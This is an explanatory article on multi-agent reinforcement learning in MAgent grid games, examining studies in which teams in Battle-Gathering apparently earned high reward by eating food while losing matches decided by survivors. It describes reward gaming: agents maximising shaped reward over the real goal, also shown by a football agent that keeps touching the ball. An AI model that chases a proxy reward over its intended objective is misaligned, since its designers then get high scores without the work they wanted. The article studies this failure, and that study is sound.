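# Reward shortcuts in battle-and-gathering games: agents that collect food instead of attacking rivals

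## How the games work and how agents learn to play them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several agents in the same environment. Researchers often study it in simple grid games where teams of agents fight, forage for food, or do both. In one of these games, Battle-Gathering, agents earn rewards for eating and for attacking rivals, but the team with the most survivors wins the match, so a team can earn a high total reward and still lose.

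### Reward, return and Q-values

An agent's reward is the number it receives after each step. Its return is the sum of its rewards over a match, usually with later rewards counted for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent currently observes, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The designer's other intentions affect training only if they affect the reward.

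Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to do by hand. In a column of five squares, the agent can move up or down from any of the three middle squares. The game ends when it enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The discount factor, γ, makes a reward worth less the longer an agent takes to reach it. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 1 if the agent collects it on the next move, 0.9 if it takes two moves and 0.81 if it takes three. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and then following a given policy (here, the best one). In the square just above the goal, going down has a Q-value of 1 and going up has one of 0.81, because the agent then has to come back.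 An agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value walks straight to the goal.

When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent two squares from the goal has no reason to prefer one direction over the other. When γ = 1, a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one, so both directions from the middle square are worth 1, since the agent can always turn round later.

Agents don't start out knowing the Q-values. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating them, applies this update after every move:

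Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the current square, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next square. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information, and the learning rate η sets how much of that difference the update closes.

In Murphy's example, all the estimates begin at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. During the first game, the agent wanders until it happens to step onto the goal, and only the value of that last move changes, to 1. In the second game, the value of the move before it rises to 0.9, and in the third, the value of the move before that rises to 0.81. The updates spread backwards one square per game, but they can't start until the agent has stumbled on the reward. For this reason, Q-learning agents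 take a random action some of the time, often at first and less often later. In bigger games, where no table could hold every situation, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

### What changes when many agents learn

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a foraging game as its running example. Three robots move around a grid collecting apples, some of which take two or more robots to collect. Each robot has six possible actions, so a central controller for all three would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations at every step. Independent learning is the usual way to avoid this. Each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment. In a two-robot version, independent learners learned the task faster than a central controller did, though both ended up with the same optimal plan.

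When agents learn independently, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. An action that brought a high reward early in training may bring a low one later, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it removes most of the guarantees that Q-learning has for a single agent.

Designers also have to decide which agents receive the reward. Suppose all three robots try to collect an apple at the same moment, and two succeed together while the third fails because its skill level is too low. Under a team reward, all three receive +1, and the third robot's learning rule strengthens an action that achieved nothing. Under an individual reward, only the two that collected the apple receive anything. This matches rewards to contributions more closely, but it gives each robot a reason to reach apples before its teammates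 do. It also doesn't fully settle who deserves the credit, because, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, the two successful robots still have to learn that the third one's action was irrelevant to their reward.

An agent learning a competitive game also needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has worked extremely well in chess and Go but is less dependable elsewhere. Murphy notes that in games with hidden information, or where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss, it can cycle through strategies without improving and produce policies that a different opponent easily exploits. A team that has trained only against itself may be badly prepared for a team that plays differently, which is a good reason to run face-offs, meaning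 test matches between teams trained with different algorithms.

### MAgent and its two games

Most multi-agent test environments of the mid-2010s handled a few dozen agents at most. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform that could run up to a million on one server. The world is a grid, and a designer sets the rewards in a small description language. The designer defines an event, such as one agent attacking another, and the agents involved receive a reward whenever it happens. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source reinforcement-learning software, now maintains a version called MAgent2.

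Agents in MAgent2 see only a box of squares around themselves. The Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* page explains that the box shows obstacles, other agents, and how much health those agents have left. On each step, an agent can move or attack, but not both. Designers can switch on a coarse map of where the two teams are concentrated, but it is off by default.

In Battle, 81 red agents fight 81 blue ones on a map of 45 by 45 squares. Each agent sees a box of 13 by 13 squares, roughly 8% of the map, so it normally can't tell which army is ahead. It has 21 actions: do nothing, move to one of 12 nearby squares, or attack one of 8. According to the Farama Foundation's *Battle* page, every agent starts with 10 health points, loses 2 for each hit it takes and regains 0.1 per turn. Attacks on teammates have no effect. Killing a healthy opponent takes at least five hits, but an agent attacking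 alone needs a sixth because the opponent recovers health between hits, so attacking together is quicker. The game runs until one side has no agents left, or for 1,000 steps by default.

Gather has no teams. It places 495 agents on a much larger map, 200 by 200, with a limited supply of food, and each agent sees a 15-by-15 area. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gather* page, an agent must attack a piece of food five times before eating it but can kill another agent with one attack. Agents have 33 actions, including 28 moves and 4 attacks, and a game lasts 500 steps by default.

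These are the current default rewards. When several apply at once, the agent receives their sum.

| Event | Battle | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Making any attack | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hitting an opponent | +0.2 | nothing extra |
| Killing an opponent | +5 | nothing extra |
| Hitting food | no food in the game | +0.5 |
| Eating food | no food in the game | +5 |
| Dying | −0.1 | −1 |
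| Winning the match | nothing | no teams, so no winner |

Under the rewards in the table, a successful hit in Battle nets just under 0.1 after the penalties for the attack and the step. An agent that kills a healthy opponent alone, in six hits, earns about 5.6, nearly all of it from the kill. The penalty for dying is no larger than the penalty for attacking an empty square. The main loss from dying is the reward the agent can no longer go on to earn, which is large only if there was much left to earn.

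In Gather, an agent receives a total reward of about 6.95 for hitting a piece of food five times and then eating it. Killing another agent lowers the killer's reward by 0.11 and brings no direct reward, so it can benefit the killer only by leaving it food that the dead rival would otherwise have eaten.

Both games reward agents individually. The Farama Foundation warns that this makes coordination difficult in Battle, because an agent gets no reward when its neighbours do well. The reward values have changed slightly between versions. In the default settings researchers used in 2018, an agent lost 0.1 for attacking an empty square and 0.1 whenever an enemy hit it. The current game penalises every attack but does not penalise being hit. Reward totals from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

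### Mean field Q-learning

With 162 agents and 21 actions each, Battle has about 10^214 possible joint actions, far too many for an agent to learn a separate value for each. Mean field Q-learning, or MFQ, which Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, replaces an agent's neighbours with a single average neighbour. Write each neighbour's action as a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of the action it took, then average the lists. The result, written ā, gives the share of neighbours that took each action: if three out of four attacked to the left and one moved up, ā has 0.75 in the first place, 0.25 in the second and zeros everywhere else. Agent j then learns a Q-value that depends on the state, its own action and this average:

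Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) ← (1 − α) Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) + α [ rʲ + γ vʲ(s′) ]

This is the earlier update, slightly rearranged. The learning rate is now α, and vʲ(s′) is the value that agent j expects from the next state, given its own policy and what its neighbours tend to do there. In a toy case from the paper, agents are rewarded for pointing the same way as their neighbours, and there is no next state. If an agent with an estimate of 0.82 receives a reward of 2.0, and α = 0.1, its estimate moves to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.82), or about 0.94. Averaging keeps the problem the same size however many agents there are, but it loses information. An enemy about to land a killing blow counts no more in ā than a bystander at the edge of the neighbourhood. Because rʲ is agent j's own reward, MFQ changes how an agent takes account of others but not what it tries to maximise.

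Yang and colleagues tested MFQ on Battle with 64 agents a side. They trained four algorithms for 2,000 rounds of self-play each, then had the trained armies fight one another for another 2,000 rounds, recording win rate and total reward separately. MFQ clearly beat ordinary independent Q-learning on both measures. At least in that comparison, the army that collected more reward in plain Battle also won more often.

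### Shaped reward and the win condition

Nothing in the software ensures that the rewards agree with the win condition, the rule that decides who won. In chess, the win condition can also serve as the reward, with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and nothing before the end. Battle has no reward for winning. It gives rewards and penalties for events during the game. Rewards of this kind, which a designer adds to make learning easier, are called shaped rewards. Deciding which army won therefore requires a separate rule. In Softmax's *Magent Battle*, an online competition that uses a port of the game, the army with more soldiers standing at the end wins, whatever its soldiers would have earned under the original rewards.

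Agents are rewarded for more than winning mainly because an untrained army would hardly ever learn anything from a reward for winning alone. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a sparse reward, and *TABX* (2026), which presents a newer battle simulator, still lists exploration under sparse rewards in long tasks among the core challenges of multi-agent learning. The problem is serious in Battle because soldiers that act at random rarely land enough hits in a row to outpace the healing, so a game between them lasts a very long time, as the Farama Foundation observes. Such a game may not produce a decisive victory to learn from.

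Discounting makes it even harder to learn from a reward at the end of the game. Yang and colleagues used γ = 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away keeps about 8% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away is worth essentially nothing. Even if the signal did get through, a single result at the end would have to be divided among 81 soldiers and all their actions. A reward of 0.2 for a hit, by contrast, arrives at once and goes to the soldier that struck.

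Shaping is risky because it can change which policy is best. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Battle's bonuses are less likely to cause this problem, because most of the reward comes from kills, and every kill also removes a soldier from the other army. Eating food can earn a bonus without reducing the number of rivals.

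## The evidence from the Battle-Gathering experiments

Three studies trained teams in Battle-Gathering and then tested them in face-offs. Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, led the first two, in 2020 and 2021. In both, the algorithm that earned the most reward also won the most matches. In the third, published in 2023 by a group at Tongji University in Shanghai, the algorithm with the highest score in the results table reportedly lost to all the others. That score consists almost entirely of reward, and much of the reward probably came from food.

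### The 2020 study: four teams

Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, made Battle-Gathering by merging two MAgent games, Gather and a battle between several teams. They wanted to fix a weakness in MFQ, which averages all of an agent's neighbours even if they are on teams that behave differently. Their algorithm, multi-type mean field Q-learning (MTMFQ), keeps a separate average for each type of neighbour, and in Battle-Gathering each team counted as a type.

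The game had four teams of 72 agents. Health, damage and healing were the same as in Battle. A kill earned 80, 90 or 100 points depending on the victim's team, and a hit earned 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. These values differed so that the teams would develop different strategies. Food earned 80 points, plus 0.5 for each hit needed to capture it, so it was worth about as much as the least valuable kill.

The experiments compared MTMFQ with MFQ, independent Q-learning and mean field actor-critic (MFAC), a relative of MFQ that trains a policy directly instead of deriving one from Q-values. Each algorithm trained for 2,000 matches against clones of itself. Then one team from each algorithm competed on the same map for 1,000 matches of up to 500 steps. The results are averages over 50 repetitions of the whole experiment.

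MTMFQ earned the most reward in training, and its results levelled off after about 1,500 matches, compared with about 1,800 for the others. It also led the face-offs in both wins and total reward, so there was no sign here of a team earning a lot of reward but losing.

The comparison wasn't quite even, though. MTMFQ always played as the team that earned its largest bonuses for attacking MFAC's team, and MFAC had been the weakest algorithm in the version without food. The algorithms rotated between teams in another of the paper's games, but not in this one.

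### The 2021 study: two teams with limited vision

*Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reduced the game to two teams and restricted what agents could see. In the main version, an agent saw other agents only within 6 units and took account of at most the 20 nearest, so it often couldn't locate an enemy. It always knew the position of every piece of food on the map.

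The new algorithm, POMFQ, is a version of MFQ for agents that see only some of their neighbours. The agent counts the actions of the neighbours it can see and treats the counts as incomplete evidence of how nearby agents are behaving. It then draws 100 random estimates consistent with that evidence and averages them. The randomness makes the agent explore more, which helps it avoid settling too early on a mediocre strategy.

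The study also included Multibattle, a game with the same basic rules but no food, in which a kill earned 200 points. In Battle-Gathering, a kill earned only 5 points and food earned 80, so one meal was worth as much as 16 kills. If both teams had the same number of survivors after 500 steps, the team with more reward won, so food could decide a match only as a tie-break.

Each algorithm trained for 2,000 matches and then played 1,000 matches against each of the others, with results averaged over 20 independent runs. POMFQ earned more reward than the other algorithms from about the 900th training match onwards and clearly won the face-offs. As in 2020, the algorithm that earned the most reward also won the most matches. MFQ and independent Q-learning performed about equally well, and MFAC lost to all the others.

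An appendix contains the earliest report of teams that specialised in food. The authors gave independent Q-learning and MFQ a recurrent network, which lets an agent use information from earlier steps. In Multibattle, these recurrent teams got stuck early and barely improved. In Battle-Gathering they did reasonably well, and the authors concluded that the teams had learned to gather food very well but had not learned to fight. The recurrent teams lost to POMFQ, which fought and gathered reasonably well.

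That conclusion is plausible, since the same two learners had failed in the game without food. But the recurrent teams also earned less reward than POMFQ in training, so although they concentrated on food and lost, they are not an example of teams that lost despite earning more. The paper says only that the teams "seem" to have learned this behaviour, and it gives no counts of meals or kills.

### The 2023 study: high scores and lost matches

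*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (Yang, Liu and Zhou, 2023) used the three games of the 2021 study and introduced GAMFQ, another variant of MFQ. A neural network takes the features of the visible neighbours, such as their position, health and team, and marks each neighbour 1 or 0. GAMFQ then averages the actions of only those marked 1.

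In one example, most of an agent's teammates are moving down, although moving up would help to surround the enemy. POMFQ gives "down" a probability of 0.42 and "up" only 0.31, because it counts every neighbour equally. GAMFQ is meant to pick out the few neighbours whose actions are relevant, but it is still trained to maximise the same reward as the other algorithms.

Each match had 25 agents a side on a map of 28 by 28 squares. MFQ, MFAC, POMFQ and GAMFQ each trained for 2,000 rounds of self-play, which produced two teams per algorithm, A and B. Each pair of algorithms then played 1,000 face-offs: 500 between team A of one and team B of the other, and 500 with the letters swapped.

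They then reported a table of what they call ELO scores and a bar chart of matches won for each game. The two broadly agree in Multibattle, where GAMFQ had the highest single score and won more than 70% of its matches against each opponent, but they conflict in Battle-Gathering. The table below summarises each algorithm's six scores, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Algorithm | Lowest score | Highest score | Average | Face-offs, as the authors describe them |
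|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ | 8,227 | 13,788 | 10,435 | lost to all the others |
| POMFQ | 8,526 | 12,722 | 10,049 | middling |
| GAMFQ | 5,525 | 10,751 | 7,871 | clearly ahead |
| MFAC | −88 | 49 | −18 | middling |

MFQ had the highest average score but the worst results. GAMFQ had the best results, with an average score about a quarter lower than MFQ's. MFAC also had better results than MFQ, although its average score was close to zero.

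Yang, Liu and Zhou explain the scores by saying that "some algorithms tend to eat food to get rewards quickly" instead of attacking, even though the number of surviving agents decides the match. They give this explanation in a single short passage and don't test it.

MFQ's lead over POMFQ is less impressive than it looks in the table. Its two highest scores both came against MFAC, which left MFQ almost all the available reward. Against POMFQ, MFQ scored higher in one pairing (8,760 to 8,526) and lower in the other (8,227 to 8,632). It also scored higher than GAMFQ in one pairing (10,870 to 6,374) and lower in the other (8,313 to 8,510). GAMFQ's results are therefore better evidence of a mismatch between wins and score than MFQ's first place is.

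### Why the "ELO" scores mostly measure reward

Elo is a rating system best known from chess. Each player has a rating, R, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. Player 1's expected score is

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After the game, the rating changes according to the difference between the actual result, S₁, and the expected one:

R₁′ = R₁ + K (S₁ − E₁)

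S₁ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one game can move a rating. Yang, Liu and Zhou set K at 32. If two players are both rated 1,500, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,516 and the loser drops to 1,484. A player who starts 400 points ahead has an expected score of about 0.91, so they gain 3 points for a win and lose 29 for a defeat. Only results affect an ordinary Elo rating, so a chess player can't raise theirs by capturing more pieces.

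Yang, Liu and Zhou use the same formulas, but they define R₁ and R₂ as the two teams' total rewards during the match. The result of the match can then change a team's score by at most 32 points. In one pairing, MFQ scored 10,870 and GAMFQ 6,374. Under the formula, a gap that large makes an MFQ victory practically certain, so MFQ gains nothing by winning and loses 32 points by losing. Even if MFQ lost all 500 matches, its score would fall by only about 0.3%.

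The published numbers also look like rewards. In ordinary Elo, one player gains what the other loses, so the total for two players never changes. In the Battle-Gathering table, the totals for the two sides range from 5,535 to 17,603. In Multibattle, a GAMFQ team scored −856 and its MFAC opponent scored −78, but two players who start with ordinary ratings of zero or more cannot both end up below zero. In one pairing, MFQ scored 12,649 and MFAC scored 49. If those were real Elo ratings, the odds would favour MFQ by more than 10^31 to 1, yet MFQ reportedly lost that match-up.

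The authors' explanation also makes sense only if the scores measure reward. Eating food could not raise a rating that depended on wins alone.

In the study's third game, in which predators hunt prey, two pairings have scores of exactly 16 and −16. The formula produces those numbers when both teams earn zero reward and one of them wins, but an average over 500 real matches would be unlikely to come out so neatly. Some scores may therefore have been calculated differently from the way the study describes. Even so, the Battle-Gathering scores are far too large, and their totals vary far too much, to be ordinary Elo ratings.

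### Which rewards did the 2023 teams receive?

Estimating how much of the reward came from food requires knowing the reward for fighting. The three studies give different values, and the 2023 account is incomplete.

| Event in Battle-Gathering | Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2020) | Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2021) | Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing food | +80 | +80 | not stated |
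| Killing a rival | +80 to +100 | +5 | +200, by implication |
| Hitting a rival | +0.2 to +0.4 | +0.2 | +5 |
| Attacking an empty square | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Each step or move | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Yang, Liu and Zhou write that agents get 5 points for "attacking" enemies and that the other rewards are the same as in Multibattle, where a kill earns 200. Read literally, this means 5 points per hit and 200 per kill. But they also say they used the 2021 environments, and the 2021 version of Battle-Gathering gave 5 points for a kill, so they may have written "attacking" where they meant "killing".

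The journal version doesn't settle the question. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph Attention Network* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) renames the algorithm GPMF and presents the agents as drones, with collisions in place of attacks and "resources" in place of food. The Battle-Gathering scores are identical, and a collision with an enemy earns 5 points, but the value of a resource is again missing. The paper's published code, *GPMF*, by yangmin32, gives some support to the idea of a slip, because it is based on the 2021 POMFQ code, according to its documentation. If the reward settings were left unchanged, a kill earned 5 points and a meal 80.

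### The most that fighting could have paid

Under the literal reading, a team would earn 25 × 200 = 5,000 points for killing all 25 rivals. Each rival has 10 health points and loses 2 per hit, so killing it takes five hits, worth 25 points in total. Hits on all 25 rivals add 625 points, bringing the total to 5,625.

Healing raises the limit because a team can hit the same rival again after it recovers. At 0.1 health points per step, one agent can regain up to 50 health points over 500 steps, and 25 agents can regain 1,250. Removing that health takes another 625 hits, which earn 3,125 points and raise the limit to 8,750. No real team would come close, because it would have to keep all 25 rivals alive and under attack for almost the whole match and then kill them all at the end.

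The same calculation with the 2021 rewards gives much lower figures:

| Rewards for fighting | Ceiling without healing | Ceiling with healing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 per kill, 5 per hit | 5,625 | 8,750 |
| 5 per kill, 0.2 per hit | 150 | 275 |

These ceilings leave out all penalties, which would only lower them. They assume that the damage and healing rates from 2020 still applied in 2023, that matches lasted 500 steps as in 2021, that dead agents didn't return, and that agents earned nothing for extra hits on a rival that was already dying. The damage rate matters most. If a hit removed only 1 health point, the higher ceiling would rise from 8,750 to 12,500, which is still below MFQ's two best scores.

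All six of MFQ's scores are above 5,625. Three are far above 8,750, and a fourth exceeds it by only 10 points, too few to count because the Elo adjustment can be as large as 32. Even with the most generous allowance for fighting, which assumes an implausible amount of healing, at least 5,000 of the 13,788 points in MFQ's best result must have come from something else. Without that healing, over 8,000 must have. Food is the only other source of reward mentioned in the paper.

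If the 2021 rewards applied, MFQ, POMFQ and GAMFQ each earned at least 95% of their reward from food rather than fighting in every pairing. At 80 points a meal, MFQ's best score corresponds to about 170 meals, or roughly seven per agent.

Another clue is that in the six pairings without MFAC, the two teams' scores always add up to between 16,701 and 17,603, even though one team sometimes took over 60% of the total. This would be expected if both teams were eating from a limited supply of food and finishing most of it. At 80 points per piece, the supply would be about 210 to 220 pieces. Points from kills would probably have varied more, since they depend on how many agents die.

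Multibattle is the closest thing to Battle-Gathering without food, and no team scored above 3,579 in it. MFQ's scores against MFAC were −142 and 610, compared with 12,649 and 13,788 in Battle-Gathering. The comparison is imperfect because separate teams were trained for each game and the rewards for fighting may also have differed. But at 200 points a kill, a score of 610 amounts to only three or four kills. A rise of more than 12,000 points is hard to explain unless the teams were collecting food.

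So the authors were very probably right that food inflated the scores, but less clearly right that only "some" algorithms pursued it. GAMFQ, the reported winner, scored above 5,625 in five of its six pairings, so it must have gathered a good deal of food too. If the 2021 rewards applied, all the teams except MFAC's got almost all of their score from food. The winning team may have differed from the losing ones in how well it fought, rather than in whether it gathered food. This fits the authors' pictures of a match against POMFQ, in which they describe GAMFQ's agents as having learned to surround their opponents.

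### How could MFAC beat MFQ while earning nothing?

The strangest result is that MFAC reportedly beat MFQ while scoring close to zero, even though MFQ scored over 12,000 against it. MFAC could not have won these matches on the tie-break, because MFQ had far more reward. It must have finished with more agents alive, which required killing more agents than it lost. Kills earn points, so something must have offset the points MFAC earned from them.

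Penalties could have caused this. A team of 25 that survives for 500 steps loses 62.5 points through the step penalty alone. It also takes 12,500 actions, and loses another 0.1 points for each one that attacks an empty square.

With the 2021 rewards, MFAC could have fought well and still scored zero by sometimes attacking empty squares. A team that killed all 25 rivals would earn about 150 points, or 87.5 after the step penalty. Just 875 attacks on empty squares, 7% of the team's actions, would reduce that to zero.

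It is much harder if a kill earned 200 points and a hit earned 5. Each kill would then be worth 225 points, including the hits. Even a team that spent nearly every action attacking empty squares could cancel out the points from only about six kills. MFAC could still have won, but only in matches where very few agents died. That is possible, since MFQ's low scores against MFAC in Multibattle suggest that the two algorithms killed few agents when they met, and one extra survivor is enough to win.

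The penalties therefore make the result possible, and more plausible if the 2021 rewards applied, but they don't show that it happened. In the 2021 study, MFAC lost to every other algorithm in Battle-Gathering, while MFQ was competitive. Yang, Liu and Zhou report the reverse without comment. The difference could come from chance in training, a change to the game, or a mistake in the text or the chart. If Yang, Liu and Zhou accidentally swapped MFQ and MFAC, the clearest example of an algorithm that earned high reward but lost would disappear. GAMFQ would still have won the most matches with less reward than MFQ or POMFQ.

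### Missing measurements

None of the three studies reports how many meals the teams ate, how many rivals they killed or how many of their own agents survived. Every statement about the teams' behavior, including the estimates above, relies on reward totals or on impressions from watching matches. A reward total of 8,500 could come from a team that ate constantly and ignored its enemies, or from one that ate almost as much and also fought well.

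No one ran Battle-Gathering without food, or with the food's value changed, while keeping everything else the same. If food was drawing agents away from fighting, teams trained with less valuable food should kill more rivals and win more often against a fixed opponent. If MFQ still lost without food, the problem would be how it fights.

The 2023 results may also depend heavily on chance. The earlier studies averaged 20 and 50 independent runs, but Yang, Liu and Zhou describe only one training run per algorithm, which produced teams A and B. One GAMFQ team scored 5,525 against MFAC and the other 10,751, although both were trained with the same algorithm under the same rules. This uncertainty comes from training, so repeating the training would reduce it, but running more face-offs between the same teams wouldn't. If the researchers still have the original teams, they could also replay the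 matches and count the meals and kills.

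## Why a learner may choose food over fighting

In the 2020 version of Battle-Gathering, a meal and a kill earned similar rewards, so the better choice depended on how long each took and how likely it was to succeed. This makes the 2020 values a good worked example. The 2021 values made one meal worth 16 kills, so differences in time and likelihood of success would matter much less.

### One meal against one kill

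Suppose an agent is standing next to a piece of food and an enemy that doesn't move or hit back. Each takes five hits, at one hit per step. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues gave agents 0.5 for each hit on food and 80 for capturing it. The discount factor in this example is 0.95, the value that Yang, Liu and Zhou used in 2023.

Counting from the first hit, discounting multiplies the rewards for the five hits by 1, 0.95, 0.95², 0.95³ and 0.95⁴, which add up to about 4.52. The reward for the capture comes with the fifth hit, so it keeps 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of its value. The meal is worth

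0.5 × 4.52 + 80 × 0.815 ≈ 67

and the best-paid enemy is worth

0.4 × 4.52 + 100 × 0.815 ≈ 83

| Target | Reward per hit | Final reward | Value at the first hit | Length of chase that cancels its lead over food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.5 | 80 | 67.4 | |
| Best-paid enemy | 0.4 | 100 | 83.3 | 4.1 steps |
| Middle enemy | 0.3 | 90 | 74.7 | 2.0 steps |
| Worst-paid enemy | 0.2 | 80 | 66.1 | no lead to cancel |

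Each step of a chase multiplies the value of the kill by 0.95. After four steps, the most valuable enemy is worth 67.8, still slightly more than the food. After five, it is worth 64.4. The penalty of 0.01 per move makes almost no difference.

In that comparison, the agent can have only one of the two. If it can have both, chasing a rival first also delays eating, and even a two-step chase makes eating first the better plan.

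Healing can shorten these distances. If the enemy heals between hits, as in Battle, a lone attacker needs a sixth hit, which lowers the value of the highest-reward enemy to 79.5 and the break-even chase to just over three steps. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* gives the recovery rate but doesn't specify whether an agent heals while under attack. In *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021), which uses related MAgent games, health returns only on steps without an attack. Under that rule, five hits are enough.

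### When the kill is uncertain

Real enemies run away and hit back. Let p be the probability that the attacker lands the last blow and, to simplify, suppose it collects the rewards for its hits either way. Attacking the enemy with the highest reward is then worth about 1.8 + 81.5p, which equals the value of the meal when p is 0.81. So even without a chase, the attacker has to succeed more than four times in five for attacking to be the better choice. For the middle enemy, it has to succeed nine times in ten.

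Help from a teammate makes a kill more likely, but the attacker may lose the reward to that teammate. MAgent rewards agents individually, so we assume that only the agent that lands the last blow gets the 100 points. Two agents attacking together kill a healthy enemy in three steps. If each has an even chance of landing the last blow, each can expect about 46 points, well below the 67 for a meal.

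Pairs do finish two steps sooner, which helps if another enemy is within reach. If they could go straight from one highest-reward enemy to the next, they would get slightly more reward than agents that ate without a break. But if they have to walk even one step between targets, the agents that eat get more. Eating also carries some risk, because another agent can take the last bite.

The direct penalty for dying is only 1 point, but a dead agent also loses all its future meals. Suppose an agent can start a new meal every ten steps. Its current and future meals are together worth 67.4 / (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 168, of which about 101 comes from future meals. If it first kills the enemy with the highest kill reward and then eats on the same schedule, the total is about 184. A 9% chance of dying before the kill would cancel that advantage, and in an even duel the chance of dying would be closer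 to 50%.

This leaves out one benefit of fighting. Killing an enemy stops it from attacking the agent while the agent eats. The values for food above hold only while nearby enemies don't attack.

### Delay and credit assignment

Killing rivals early could leave more food for the survivors, but with a discount factor of 0.95, an extra meal 50 steps in the future adds only about 6 points to the value of attacking now. Delay also slows learning. The value of a meal spreads back quickly to the earlier steps because a meal always ends with the same short sequence of hits on a stationary target, whereas a pursuit can go differently every time.

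It is also harder to tell which actions deserve credit for a kill than for a meal, because the agent that does the work of getting food usually receives the reward. In a fight, an agent may corner an enemy, or take it from full health down to its last 2 points, and earn no more than 0.4 per hit while a teammate collects 100 for the kill. The first agent's reward then does little to reinforce its useful actions.

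*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) shows that this can fail badly even in a tiny game. Two agents each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1.0 if both doors are opened, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Its partner doesn't see the drop, and the shared reward comes only after the partner has found the key and reached the other door.

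Each algorithm ran in ten simulations, with 32 copies of the game running for 10,000 episodes in each. By the end, every algorithm earned the shared reward less often than agents acting at random. Some still learned to open their own doors, but others stopped opening them.

Malenfant and Richards added each agent's last action to what it observed. Simple policy-gradient agents, which adjust their policy directly towards higher reward, then began to earn the shared reward much more often than chance. The delay hadn't changed, so delay alone can't explain the earlier failure. The agents had lacked a usable record of having dropped the key. The more specialised multi-agent algorithms still failed, so the missing record wasn't the only problem.

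The parallel with Battle-Gathering is only partial, because agents in that game can see nearby teammates and are rewarded immediately for hits. But in both games, a few actions reliably reward the agent itself, while a larger gain depends on what another player does next.

### Risk and coordination

An agent is much safer attacking an enemy with a teammate than alone. Two attackers kill the enemy on the third step, so it can land at most three hits, which take 6 of an attacker's 10 health points. A lone attacker is evenly matched with its enemy. Whether attacking is worthwhile therefore depends on whether a teammate joins in, while an agent can eat without help.

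Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which each hunter earns 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one that chose the hare earns 3 and the other takes a loss.

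Suppose the loss is 5. If a hunter's partner chooses the stag with probability q, the stag is worth 4q − 5(1 − q) and the hare is worth 3q + (1 − q). The stag is better only when q is above 6/7. If both hunters start with a probability below 6/7, learning pushes both towards the hare. As each becomes less likely to choose the stag, the stag becomes a worse choice for the other.

If the starting points are random, both players begin with less than a 6/7 chance of hunting the stag about 73% of the time, so at most 27% of runs can end with both hunting it. If the loss is 100, the limit is 2%. Tang and colleagues ran a standard policy-gradient algorithm ten times at each of several losses. It rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the loss grew.

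Agents can fail to coordinate even when they risk no loss. In an example from *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), two agents get a reward of 2 when both choose action a, 1 when both choose b, and 0 when they differ. If each starts with less than a one-in-three chance of choosing a, then b gives both a higher average reward, and they settle on b for a reward of 1. A single controller choosing for both agents would not have this problem.

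Researchers call a common form of this failure relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average result over everything its partner might do, although the action is excellent with the right partner. The "climbing" game in *QSIM* (2026) is a good illustration:

| First agent's action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
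| C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Both agents receive the number shown. The best result, 11, requires the first agent to play C and its partner to play A. But if the partner plays at random, C earns the first agent −6.3 on average and A earns 3.7. The partner likewise gets its best average from C if the first agent plays at random, so the agents start with A and C, for a payoff of 5. If they then take turns improving their choices, the payoff rises to 6 and then to 7, where both play B. They stop there because the payoff would fall if either agent changed its choice alone.

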